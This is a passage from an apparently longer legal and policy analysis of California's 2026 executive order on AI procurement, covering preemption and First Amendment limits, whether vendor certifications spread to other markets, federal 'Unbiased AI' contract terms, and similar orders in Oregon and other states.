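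The state's size is a weaker objection to premise 3. The engine makers argued that government purchases made up such a large share of the market that they would undermine national uniformity. The Ninth Circuit found no evidence of this in the record, and the engine makers cited no case in which a court had denied a state the doctrine's protection because it was too powerful a buyer. A better-documented claim about California's influence on AI companies might fare better, but the court would have to go beyond existing precedent to accept it.

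### Clause 3 and Wisconsin's blacklist

Clause 3, on excluding companies that have lost in court, is the part of the Order most like a Wisconsin rule that the Supreme Court struck down. That rule also excluded companies for past violations that courts had confirmed.

| | Wisconsin's blacklist | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for exclusion | Three violations of the NLRA in five years | A court finding that a company unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties |
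| Law the company broke | One federal statute | Any state or federal law on these subjects |
| Length of exclusion | Three years | Left to GovOps' recommendations |
| Exceptions | Emergencies, and supplies for equipment the state already owned | Left to GovOps' recommendations |

California could defend clause 3 as a way to protect itself as a customer. A company that illegally sold its users' location data is a poor choice to hold the medical records of people on public health insurance, and a private insurer would probably avoid it for the same reason. Wisconsin could not make a similar defense because it admitted that it wanted to deter violations.

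That defense works only if the violation bears on how the company would perform the contract. If a court found that a social media company had illegally helped suppress votes, the violation would be serious but would have little bearing on the company's ability to supply translation software, so excluding it would look like punishment. To reduce that risk, GovOps could recommend that officials decide case by case whether a violation makes a supplier unreliable for the work in question. An automatic ban would be much closer to Wisconsin's, which the Court criticized for operating in a "rigid and undiscriminating manner".

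Gould's record shows why such judgment is useful. Under federal labor law, an employer that thinks the Board was wrong to approve a union election cannot appeal directly. It has to refuse to bargain, wait for the Board to bring a case, and then ask a court to decide. One of Gould's violations arose this way, so Wisconsin was partly punishing the company for using the only route to court. A similar problem could arise under clause 3 if a company lost a good-faith test case about an unsettled privacy law. GovOps could also avoid excluding a company for what a division did before the company sold it.

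The bigger difference is in the federal law. *Gould* depended on the NLRA, under which one federal agency enforces a national labor policy and states may not add their own remedies. AI has no comparable scheme. No single agency is in charge of it, and neither the December order nor the Framework is a statute. A company therefore could not argue today that clause 3 adds a state penalty to a comprehensive federal AI law.

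In *Brown*, the Court held that Congress had deliberately left employers' speech unregulated, so states could not regulate it either. The Court inferred that choice from a detailed statute that Congress had amended to protect employers' speech. A company might also argue that Congress has likewise left AI to the market, but it could point only to Congress's inaction. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI regulation is strong evidence that Congress had not decided to keep the states out.

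But Clause 3 also covers violations of other laws, some of which are part of federal regulatory schemes. An employer that illegally punished workers for discussing a union may have violated the NLRA and could also be said to have undermined their freedom of speech. If California excluded the company on that basis, it would be doing almost exactly what Wisconsin did, and the exclusion would probably be preempted under *Gould*. GovOps should at least recommend an exception for NLRA violations. Violations of employment discrimination law are safer grounds for exclusion, because Congress has generally allowed state discrimination laws to operate alongside federal ones.

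Cleary Gottlieb points to another possible conflict: California could penalize conduct that the Trump administration considers lawful, which would be awkward for a company that sells to both governments. But conflicting with the administration's policy is not the same as conflicting with a federal statute, and under clause 3 a court would already have ruled the conduct illegal.

Congress could change this analysis by passing a national AI law with its own penalties. The FRONTIER Act would create such a scheme for catastrophic risks, which overlap little with clause 3. Its exception for state purchasing would also help California under *Gould*, because the Court said preemption does not apply to spending decisions that Congress intentionally left to the states.

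### The recital about shaping markets

The recitals in Newsom's Order, as published by the California Governor's Office, describe procurement as among the strongest tools a government has "to shape market behavior". His opponents could use this quotation to argue that the state is acting as a regulator, since an ordinary customer does not usually announce that it wants to change how a whole market behaves.

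Some supporters of the Order read it the same way. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes the recital and argues that AI companies seeking state contracts must now "play by California rules", with "no legislation needed". The piece overstates what the Order requires, but it expresses the objection to premise 2 well. If the state's aim is to get the results of legislation without passing any, a court may question whether to treat it as a buyer.

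The recital would count against California, mainly because of *Brown*. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the preamble of the California law as a candid admission that the legislature wanted to advance a labor policy, not to buy goods and services efficiently. The Court also quoted *Boston Harbor*'s description of a true market participant as one "with no interest in setting policy". Taken literally, that description would exclude Newsom's Order.

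The Ninth Circuit gave motive much less weight in *Engine Manufacturers*. It accepted that the fleet rules were meant to reduce pollution, but held that policy goals do not matter if the state is really participating in the market. It also quoted another appeals court's view that preemption depends on "what legislation does, not why legislators voted for it". However, the Ninth Circuit decided the case ten months before *Brown*, and it took its two-part test from the decision that the Supreme Court reversed in *Brown*. The test probably survives, since both courts agreed that California had acted as a regulator in that case. But after *Brown*, it is harder to argue that a state's declared purpose is irrelevant.

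The two cases are consistent if a court looks at the condition before the stated purpose. A city could reasonably want cleaner buses, even though the rule was also an environmental policy. The limits in *Brown* did little to help California get what its grants were supposed to pay for, so the preamble confirmed what the Court could already see in the law. On this reading, the recital would do little to weaken the state's defense of a certification about the accuracy of a state chatbot. It would do more to weaken the defense of a promise about a company's other customers, because the state would have trouble showing any purpose other than the one Newsom announced.

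California could also quote another recital, in which Newsom wrote that the state has a responsibility to ensure that generative AI tools are "deployed transparently and in ways that protect privacy". The sentence is about the state's own use of AI, which is a buyer's concern. DGS could strengthen the state's case by explaining, in any future solicitation, how each question on the form helps it choose a supplier.

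### What Congress could do about state purchasing

The argument applies only to ordinary preemption. The market participant doctrine is a presumption about what Congress intends, so Congress can override it by making a different intent clear. In *Engine Manufacturers*, the Ninth Circuit noted that Congress could amend the Clean Air Act if state purchasing undermined it.

A general ban on state rules might not cover a state's own purchasing. The Clean Air Act bars states from adopting or enforcing "any standard" on emissions from new vehicles, but the Ninth Circuit found no sign that Congress meant to stop states from using their own money to buy cleaner ones. By the same reasoning, a court could presume that the ban in the June draft of the Great American AI Act does not apply to California's own contracts, even though the draft has no exception for them. The written exception in the FRONTIER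 Act would still be more reliable for the state, because a court might find that Congress had rebutted the presumption.

Congress could cover state purchasing more clearly by forbidding states to impose AI requirements "as a condition of a state contract". California might then argue that the Constitution protects a state's control over its own purchases. The Ninth Circuit said that some aspects of the doctrine might have "a constitutional dimension", but it did not decide the question. Crosby makes this argument harder for California, because federal law in that case stopped Massachusetts from choosing its suppliers as it wished.

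Congress can also preempt a purchasing rule without mentioning purchasing, as it did with its sanctions on Burma. If a federal AI law let an official decide when to penalize a developer, a state's refusal to buy from developers the official had chosen not to penalize might interfere with that decision. No such statute exists, and a confident prediction would require an expert reading of its text.

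### Conditions on what suppliers say

Even if no federal statute preempts a certification, the First Amendment limits what the state can ask suppliers to say. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). In 2003, Congress authorized billions of dollars for private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. Groups could not use the money to promote prostitution, and to receive it they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution.

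Several groups challenged the requirement to have a policy because they wanted to remain neutral. They worked with prostitutes to prevent infections and feared that declaring a position would make this harder. They also worried about having to censor discussions they paid for with private money.

The Court agreed with them, 6–2. It began with the general rule that anyone who dislikes a funding condition can turn down the money. But it distinguished conditions that define what a government program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. The ban on using federal money to promote prostitution already protected the program. The policy requirement went further, because a group could not declare one belief in its federally funded work and the opposite "on its own time and dime". The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients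 of Federal Funds* (2013) similarly stresses that the policy had to apply to the whole organization, not just to the federal funds.

Like the policy requirement, Clause 1 asks about an organization's policies, but most of what it covers is easier to defend. A company that attests that it tests its chatbot for bias describes its own conduct without having to endorse the state's opinion. The information also helps the state decide what to buy.

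A badly drafted form could still cause problems if, for example, it required every bidder to declare that AI systems discriminate against minorities and that governments should regulate them more strictly. A company that wanted to sell scheduling software would then have to take California's side in a political dispute, and it could not take the other side in its advertising or testimony to Congress. Such a requirement would closely resemble the declaration that the Court struck down.

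Clause 1's reference to free speech raises the question of how far a state contract can control a supplier's speech. California can require that a chatbot on the motor vehicle department's website give no partisan advice, because the state is deciding what its own website should say. If it required the supplier to change the political answers of the chatbot it offers to the public, it would be using the contract to control speech outside the contract. The Court admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because a government can always define its program broadly enough to include the condition. A form limited to the product the state is buying would avoid most of this difficulty.

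A condition could pass the First Amendment test and still be preempted. In *Brown*, California cited spending restrictions that the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld under the First Amendment, but the Court replied that the question was whether the state law obstructed federal labor policy. DGS would have to check a certification against both the First Amendment and preemption law.

The First Amendment also restricts how the state uses the answers. Anthropic persuaded Judge Lin, but not the D.C. Circuit, that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against it for its public statements. If DGS marked down a bidder because its chief executive had attacked Newsom's AI policies, the bidder could bring the same kind of claim against California.

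## Whether California's terms change what AI companies do elsewhere

Even if California's certifications survive every legal challenge, they might change nothing outside the state's own offices. Newsom asserts in a recital that procurement can shape markets, but the Order offers no evidence for this. Some commentators accepted the claim anyway. The opinion piece in Bloomberg Government said the Order had "finally given AI guardrails teeth", and Pillsbury predicts that California's standard terms will affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) makes the more modest claim that procurement is the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector, which could be true even if private customers saw no difference.

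### How one customer's terms can reach everyone

When one customer makes a new demand, a company can make a separate version for that customer or change its product for everyone. It will normally choose whichever costs less. The cost of changing the product for everyone includes any sales it loses because other customers dislike the change. If both options cost more than the customer is worth, the company gives up the sale.

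California's terms will spread beyond the state only if applying them to all its customers costs a company less than making a separate California version. It must also cost less than the company's profit from selling to the state, before subtracting the cost of either option.

The numbers in this example are invented. A large developer makes $20 million a year in profit from California. A small vendor, which builds chatbots for government offices on a licensed model, makes $300,000.

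| Condition | Company | Cost of applying it to everyone (E) | Cost of a California version (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each version in Spanish | Large developer | $2 million | $6 million | Tests for everyone |
| | Small vendor | $100,000 | $150,000 | Tests for everyone |
| Disable identifying people from photos | Large developer | $50 million | $500,000 | Disables it only for California |
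| | Small vendor | $20,000 | $60,000 | Disables it for everyone |
| Sell no surveillance tools to anyone | Large developer | $50 million | Impossible | Gives up the state's business |
| | Small vendor | $0 | Impossible | Agrees, and changes nothing |

The large developer sells one model to everyone, so running the Spanish tests once benefits all its customers. Some of those customers pay for photo identification, so the developer keeps the feature and switches it off in the state's accounts. A promise about its other contracts can't be limited to California, and keeping it would cost the developer more than the state's business is worth. The small vendor has less business elsewhere to lose, so it accepts the state's terms more easily, but its acceptance also changes less elsewhere.

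So California changes what the large developer does elsewhere only when the change is cheap. A cheap change can still be valuable, since a $2 million test might prevent wrong answers for millions of people. But the developer might have run the test anyway, in which case the state would deserve no credit.

### Green buildings in California

To find out whether a purchasing rule changed anything, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) tried to estimate this for California cities between 2001 and 2008. Some cities had required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a rating system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. They examined whether private developers in those cities also registered more buildings for LEED, even though the rules did not cover private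 buildings.

The cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched them with cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered vehicles, a stand-in for residents' environmental preferences. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without one. The cities with a rule had 2.1 more private registrations for each year it had been in place, which Simcoe and Toffel describe as a 30% increase. Neighboring cities without a rule had about 12% more private registrations than their own matched controls.

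The result for the 26 cities is less certain than it appears from these figures. When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after they adopted a rule, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The effect on neighboring cities, a larger group, remained significant.

The rules seem to have worked differently from the invented example, because every building is a separate project and no developer could save money by avoiding a special version for the city. Simcoe and Toffel think the cities solved a coordination problem. Developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, and those professionals were waiting for developers who wanted it. A city's own projects gave the professionals a reason to learn it. Cities with a rule gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than their controls, although the estimate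 is significant only at the 10% level.

Bias testing could have a similar problem. Independent testing firms have little reason to develop a test that no customer requires, and AI developers have little reason to pay for one that no customer recognizes. DGS could give both a reason to invest by naming a particular test in its solicitations. Clause 1 instead lets each company explain its own policies, whereas 90% of the cities' purchasing rules for buildings specified LEED.

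Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where the government buys little, where suppliers gain few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. In the case of green building, governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and LEED-certified buildings rented for 3% to 5% more. Standards for testing AI bias are still new, which makes California's terms more likely to have influence elsewhere. But the state surely buys much less than 26% of what AI companies sell.

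The study also counted registrations, which declare an intention to seek certification. A purchasing rule can spread a label without spreading all the benefits people expect from it. Developers could earn LEED points with something as cheap as a bike rack, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

### Technology purchases

Simcoe and Toffel cite a closer parallel to the coordination problem. Corts found in a 2010 study that when governments bought vehicles that could run on either gasoline or ethanol, local filling stations began to supply more ethanol. Simcoe and Toffel also cite a suggestion that governments' preference for Energy Star computers led to more innovation in energy-efficient electronics.

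Cloud computing shows that suppliers can respond to the same buyer in opposite ways. Federal agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, a common security review. Amazon built GovCloud, a set of isolated data centers for sensitive government work, while Google sought approval for its ordinary commercial cloud. Google's private customers therefore use infrastructure that meets the federal standard. This example doesn't establish how much federal purchasing changed Google's practices, since Google might have adopted many of the same controls for its banking customers.

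No one can yet measure the Order's effect on what companies do outside state contracts, as Simcoe and Toffel did for green building procurement policies, because there is no public sign of a certification in any state solicitation.

### How much business California offers

The most obvious objection to Newsom's claim is that California is a small customer for a large AI company. In the state's biggest known AI deal, Newsom's office announced on 29 June 2026 that state agencies could buy Claude at half price through a new CDT portal, with training and technical support, and that cities and counties would get the same terms. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the state released no estimate of the cost, so the deal doesn't show how large a customer California is.

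If, hypothetically, 200,000 public employees each used a $20-a-month subscription, the vendor would collect $48 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be about a quarter of 1%. The state's total technology spending is far larger, but most of it presumably goes to things other than AI models.

California's small share of a company's revenue matters less than the objection suggests, because the comparison of E, S and P does not include total revenue. A developer that can earn $20 million by spending $2 million should do so whether its revenue is $100 million or $20 billion. The small share is decisive only if the state wants something that would drive away other customers, because a large company has many more of them to lose.

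Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this pattern, since the company did not give up its last two restrictions even for an agreement worth up to $200 million.

GSA's experience is also discouraging for California. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), told contracting officers to put a long list of conditions into every solicitation for AI. GSA then took two rounds of comments. FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the revised June draft. Palantir wanted the whole rule withdrawn. GSA issued a much milder clause at the end of September. Civil liberties groups had also criticized the drafts, so the companies' objections may not be the only reason for the change. Still, if GSA had to compromise, DGS probably would too.

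GSA kept some demands that are stronger than anything in clause 1 of the Order. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs or weakens its safety guardrails. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. A developer that has to monitor its model for one large customer has already done much of the work needed to monitor it for others.

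California could have used its bargaining power in June to ask for safeguards, but the terms Maxwell reports concern price, training and support. The recommendations from DGS and CDT were not due for another month and would apply only to future contracts, so any certification would probably not cover the state's most prominent AI purchase until that agreement came up for renewal.

### Separate versions for governments

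AI companies can often satisfy one customer without changing the product that others use. A model's behavior depends partly on its training and partly on instructions and filters that the seller adds afterward. Federal agencies buying large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, may ask about instructions that a customer can add to a model's existing ones, according to the federal guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). A developer could use such instructions to stop a state chatbot from discussing elections without changing its public chatbot.

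Training a separate model for one state would be far more expensive than changing how a chatbot behaves there. So terms about a chatbot's behavior in use will mostly apply only in California, while terms about training or testing before release are more likely to affect users everywhere.

Terms about development are also the most exposed to preemption, so the state's best compromise is probably to require tests of the model it is buying. If a test reveals a fault, the developer will usually find it easier to fix the model for everyone than to maintain both faulty and corrected versions.

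### Statements that change only the paperwork

A company can write a better description of its safeguards without improving them, and a disclosure rule may require little new work. The federal purchasing guidance, for example, requires agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to send feedback, and a card summarizing the model, system or data. Vought notes that the original developer typically drafts the acceptable use policy. A large developer could send much the same documents to California without improving its chatbot.

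Defenders of disclosure can reply that writing a policy down can change what a company does. An executive who has to sign a statement about Spanish testing may ask the engineers whether they do any, and a company with no policy would have to adopt one or leave the answer blank. A published statement would also let other customers compare suppliers. These effects are plausible for small companies that have never considered the question, but less so for large developers, which already have staff who write such documents.

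The state could get more from the form by asking for results instead of policies. A developer that only has to say it tests for bias has no reason to do better next year. If it had to report its error rate in each language, DGS could prefer the more accurate model. A pass mark could weaken the incentive to improve, though. Simcoe and Toffel point out that a sharp cutoff in a purchasing rule can lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better.

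### The burden on small vendors

In the invented example, Spanish testing costs the large developer a tenth of its profit from California and the small vendor a third. Tests and legal reviews don't cost proportionally less for smaller contracts, so detailed terms tend to favor large suppliers. If the form and the tests together cost more than $300,000, the small vendor would leave the state market and California would have fewer bidders.

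Small vendors also have to take responsibility for models they did not build. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it had bought access to the model through a non-negotiable online agreement.

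GSA later made this easier. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. It must still document those efforts, collect subcontractors' attestations and report a material violation within 72 hours. GSA also set a cap of 25% of the affected order on a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting a system down after a termination for cause.

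Large companies have other advantages in selling to governments. GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates discounts for the whole federal government, did not sign its first direct contract with a small business until October 2026, according to Konkel (2026), *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

DGS could reduce the burden by splitting the form, so that the developer answers once for its model and each vendor using that model answers only for what it has added, such as its own instructions and filters. Vought set a federal precedent by letting agencies ask a vendor that did not develop the model about the controls it has added. But he acknowledges that getting information about the model itself depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A developer that wants to sell directly to California would have a reason to fill in its part, and its resellers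 could then rely on those answers.

### Selling to both governments

The Trump administration also uses purchasing to influence AI models, and its terms are more forceful than California's. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued a memorandum implementing it, M-26-04, on the same day as the December order.

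The memorandum requires agencies to put two "Unbiased AI Principles" into new contracts for LLMs. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

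Under the memorandum, agencies should modify existing contracts where practicable and state that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It supplements an April 2025 memorandum on AI purchasing, M-25-22, which replaced the Biden administration's guidance, according to a policy letter from the Department of Energy (2026).

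GSA's clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, uses softer language. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But GSA still reserves the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

One model can meet both governments' terms as they now stand:

| Subject | California's clause 1 | Federal terms | Can one model meet both? |
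|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Explain safeguards against it | Agencies may ask which outputs the filters restrict | Yes |
| Bias | Explain safeguards against "harmful bias" | Agencies may ask for bias test results, and GSA may run its own tests | Yes, often with the same tests |
| Factual accuracy | Not mentioned | Answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty | Yes |
| Ideology | Explain safeguards for free speech and other civil liberties | No hidden partisan or ideological judgments | Yes, unless California prescribes a viewpoint |
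| Surveillance | Explain safeguards against unlawful surveillance | The Pentagon wants "any lawful use" | Yes, on the wording |

California's and the federal government's approaches to bias overlap more than the political rhetoric suggests. The federal memorandum gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might change only the name of the party and compare the answers, and could also compare answers to the same benefits question in English and Spanish. Vought also says that some purchases will need benchmarks comparing a model's performance across languages. If a chatbot gives Spanish speakers more wrong answers, correcting them reduces harmful bias and makes the model more truthful.

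California's terms could conflict with federal policy if the state defined bias differently. Suppose DGS required a hiring tool to recommend men and women at equal rates, whatever their applications contained. A federal official might say that a model changed this way no longer gave objective answers. The vendor could avoid the problem by making the change only in California's settings, and the setting might satisfy the federal neutrality principle anyway if users could easily see it. Cleary Gottlieb likewise considers the state's requirements "not squarely contradictory" to federal guidance.

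The bigger risk is in how officials interpret vague terms, such as California's "harmful bias" and the federal "ideological dogma". GSA's March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as such a dogma, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A company that told California about its equity policies might have worried about how GSA would interpret them.

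The October clause reduces that worry but does not remove it. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though he sees less room for this than the earlier drafts allowed. The FTC's proposed statement on truthful outputs adds to the uncertainty, but it concerns state laws, not federal contracts.

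Federal agencies could weaken California's influence by asking vendors about any changes they made to a model to comply with a "regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", as they are allowed to do. If California is acting as a customer, as it would argue in court, its certification is not a regulation, and a vendor could leave out changes made to meet it. A cautious vendor might disclose them anyway, because a wrong answer could put a federal contract at risk. It might also keep California's changes in a separate version so that it could tell federal buyers their model was unaffected. The question would therefore give vendors a reason not to apply the state's terms to every customer, making those terms less likely to spread.

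A company, as opposed to a model, could have the most trouble satisfying both buyers on surveillance. Their terms do not formally conflict, because clause 1 concerns *unlawful* surveillance and the Pentagon wants *lawful* uses. But a company that had accepted the Pentagon's clause could not truthfully tell California that it forbids every customer to conduct mass surveillance, because some of that surveillance might be legal. It would also struggle to explain how it enforces even the narrower ban on unlawful surveillance. A supplier that, like Anthropic, cannot see how the military uses its model could describe no safeguard except the contract. If DGS asked only about the product the state was buying, the company could answer without mentioning the Pentagon.

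## What California and other states did next

In the weeks after Newsom signed the Order, several commentators predicted effects well beyond California, though they expected different ones. Cat Casey, a partner at Masters AI Legal, made the clearest prediction about other states in the Bloomberg Government opinion piece of 21 April 2026 that credited the Order with making AI guardrails enforceable. Casey argued that any government with a budget and an AI supplier has the same power as California, and that Newsom had shown how to use it. Casey wrote that there might soon be "50 states with 50 procurement standards pulling in different directions".

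Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) predicted on 3 April that companies would treat California's rules as a single national standard, because they usually adapt to the state's laws when Congress doesn't act. Policy specialists told Axios that the Order might have little legal force but would still influence what companies did. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) reached the same conclusion by comparison with privacy law, where companies that build systems to comply with California's rules typically use them everywhere. In May, Pillsbury added that companies could use their compliance with California's standards as a credential when seeking contracts elsewhere.

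The comparison with privacy law is weaker than it looks because the Order could affect only companies that want to sell to the state. California's privacy statute covers companies that do business with Californians, so a large consumer company has to comply or leave the market. Casey blurred this difference by writing that the new standards would control access to "the fourth largest economy in the world", and Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios much the same. A certification would control access only to state agencies' technology budgets, which are a very small part of that economy.

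Ropes & Gray also thought the Order might join Colorado's AI law as a national guide to best practice. Colorado has since replaced that law with a milder one.

### Three ways a purchasing standard could spread

Another governor could copy the order's text. This would be the easiest kind of influence to detect, because the new order would probably cite California's or reuse its phrases. But clause 1 only requests recommendations. The useful part to copy would be the certifications, and California has not published any.

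Other states could also adopt California's terms by buying through shared contracts. In a cooperative purchase, one state runs the competition and negotiates a master agreement, which other states join, usually by signing an addendum with their own terms. If California led a purchase and required a certification from the supplier, the certification would cover the other states without their having to issue AI orders, provided it was in the master agreement and not just in California's addendum. California's cities and counties are more likely to be the first to share its terms, since the June deal for Claude already gave them the same prices as state agencies.

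Vendors could also offer every state the same terms, which is what Axios and Ropes & Gray had in mind, and other states would not have to do anything. Whether they would depends mostly on whether a separate California version costs more than changing the product for everyone.

The certifications could spread through shared contracts or uniform vendor terms only after California had put one in a solicitation, and there is no public sign that it has. So by December 2026 they could have spread only by other governors copying them. Companies' early reactions give little indication of how they would respond to such a solicitation. Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Axios, and OpenAI said it was glad to see Newsom "continuing to lead on AI" but did not promise to change anything.

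### Oregon's procurement order

The closest match to California's order is Oregon's Executive Order 26-26, "Establishing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Procurement Standards for State Government", which Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, signed on 23 September 2026. According to KEPW – Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026), which reprints the governor's announcement, Kotek told the state's chief information officer to work out what should count as an adequate outside safety review of an AI model. She also told the state to assess whether it could require the most advanced models, known as frontier models, to have a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut them down. The chief information officer has 90 days, until 22 December, to propose how to carry out the order.

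Kotek's announcement does not mention California, but her order has the same basic design as Newsom's. Both governors told officials to propose conditions for AI suppliers, and neither put any duty on a company. Newsom's March list covers illegal content, harmful bias and civil liberties, while Kotek wants to know whether outsiders have checked that a frontier model is safe and whether anyone can turn it off.

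Those were also the main subjects of Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom had signed five days earlier. Kotek might have taken her subject from his September order and her method from his March one, or she might have arrived at both independently. Her announcement refers to AI executives' warnings about the pace of development, to models that could "break containment", and to Trump's refusal to regulate. Every governor had heard the same news that month, and any of them could have decided to act through purchasing because it does not require a legislative vote.

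Kotek presents her order as a stopgap. She promised to keep safeguards in place "until the Oregon Legislature and Congress can pass comprehensive standards", and she must reassess the need for the order every three months. Her stated reason for the order is that others have not acted yet, whereas Newsom's lawyers may have chosen purchasing partly because federal preemption would be less likely to reach it.

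A supplier could satisfy clause 1 by describing its own safeguards, but Oregon goes further and wants a third party to review them. The chief information officer must decide who is competent to review them and how much of the supplier's confidential work the reviewer must see. A large developer could probably commission one review and send it to every customer, but a small firm reselling access to the developer's model would need the developer's cooperation.

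The kill switch could mean at least two things in a purchase contract. Oregon could ask for a way to cut off its own agencies' access to a misbehaving model, which any supplier of an online service could provide cheaply. Or it could buy only from developers that can shut down a model for all their customers and inside their own offices. The second condition would cover much more than the product Oregon was buying. It would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot turn off the copies.

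The FRONTIER Act's exception for state procurement would matter more to Oregon than to California. The bill's limits on states cover outside audits of catastrophic risk, which are roughly what Oregon wants to see. Without the exception, Oregon might be unable to require them. Most of what California asks about in clause 1 would fall outside the bill anyway.

Oregon had set terms for its own use of AI before Kotek signed the order. In a procedure that took effect on 16 June 2026, the State of Oregon (2026) tells agencies to make sure that a proposed use of generative AI comes with "model and system card disclosure". These cards, usually written by the developer, summarize how a model or product works and where it fails. The procedure also prohibits using non-public data to train a model, and its attachments cover user feedback, human oversight and higher-risk uses.

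Oregon's June procedure resembles the Trump administration's purchasing guidance at least as much as it resembles the Order. Both the procedure and Vought's December 2025 memorandum tell agencies to obtain a model card and a way for users to send feedback, whereas clause 1 of the Order mentions neither. Oregon may not have copied the federal guidance, since model cards were common in the industry years before either government asked for them, and a careful buyer would think of user feedback unaided. But the overlap is a reason not to credit California with every similar state rule.

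So far, Oregon fits Casey's prediction better than Axios'. It is using the same power as California but asking suppliers different questions. If a third state asked about something else, suppliers would face the patchwork that Casey described, and the White House would have a stronger argument for removing the exception.

### Republican-led states

Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, also signed an executive order on state agencies' use of AI, in June 2026 or later. KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* describes it as setting a "pro-human approach" to adopting AI. By that description, Cox's order is closer to clause 4 of Newsom's Order, which covers how state employees use AI, than to the certifications in clause 1. KSL's summary does not mention California or terms for vendors.

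The White House had pressured Utah Republicans over AI legislation, but Cox's order concerns the state's own agencies, and both the December order and the Framework said states could keep measures of that kind.

Other Republican governors had restricted their governments' use of AI on security grounds more than a year before the Order. Greg Abbott of Texas banned the Chinese AI app DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia did the same in February. Unlike clause 1, these bans excluded a named product because of who controls it, so its maker could not have kept either state's business by explaining its safeguards.

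These bans still matter to the federal debate because they rest on the same power as California's certifications, the power of a state to decide which AI its government may use. If Congress preempted every state rule of this kind, it could displace a Texas ban on a Chinese chatbot as well as a California question about bias. Republican members of Congress therefore have their own reason to keep the exception for state purchasing.

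Virginia's more recent order uses some similar language but does not belong in this group. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22 (2026)* lists five "pillars" that data center developers must meet "to do business in the Commonwealth". The phrase refers to operating in Virginia, while clause 1 of California's order concerns companies that do business *with* the state. The pillars cover matters such as electricity costs, pollution and relations with nearby communities. Virginia's order also creates an AI task force but does not tell it to set conditions for the AI that the state buys.

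### California's safety laws

Newsom used regulation as well as purchasing. When he signed the Order, California already had a law that regulated AI companies directly, and he put most of his effort over the next eight months into strengthening it.

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in 2025. It grew out of a report on frontier models by researchers he had convened the year before. According to Akin Gump, SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to have safety frameworks, report publicly, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that developers have 15 days to report these incidents and that SB 53 protects whistleblowers. The law applies to developers whether or not they sell anything to the state.

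In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on the people and organizations that check AI systems (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

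Certification under clause 1 of the Order would be a supplier's statement about itself, whereas under SB 813 the state decides whether an outside organization is competent to examine a developer's models. SB 813 apparently does not require developers to hire such an organization, since Newsom asked his agencies a few days after signing it whether the state should require this.

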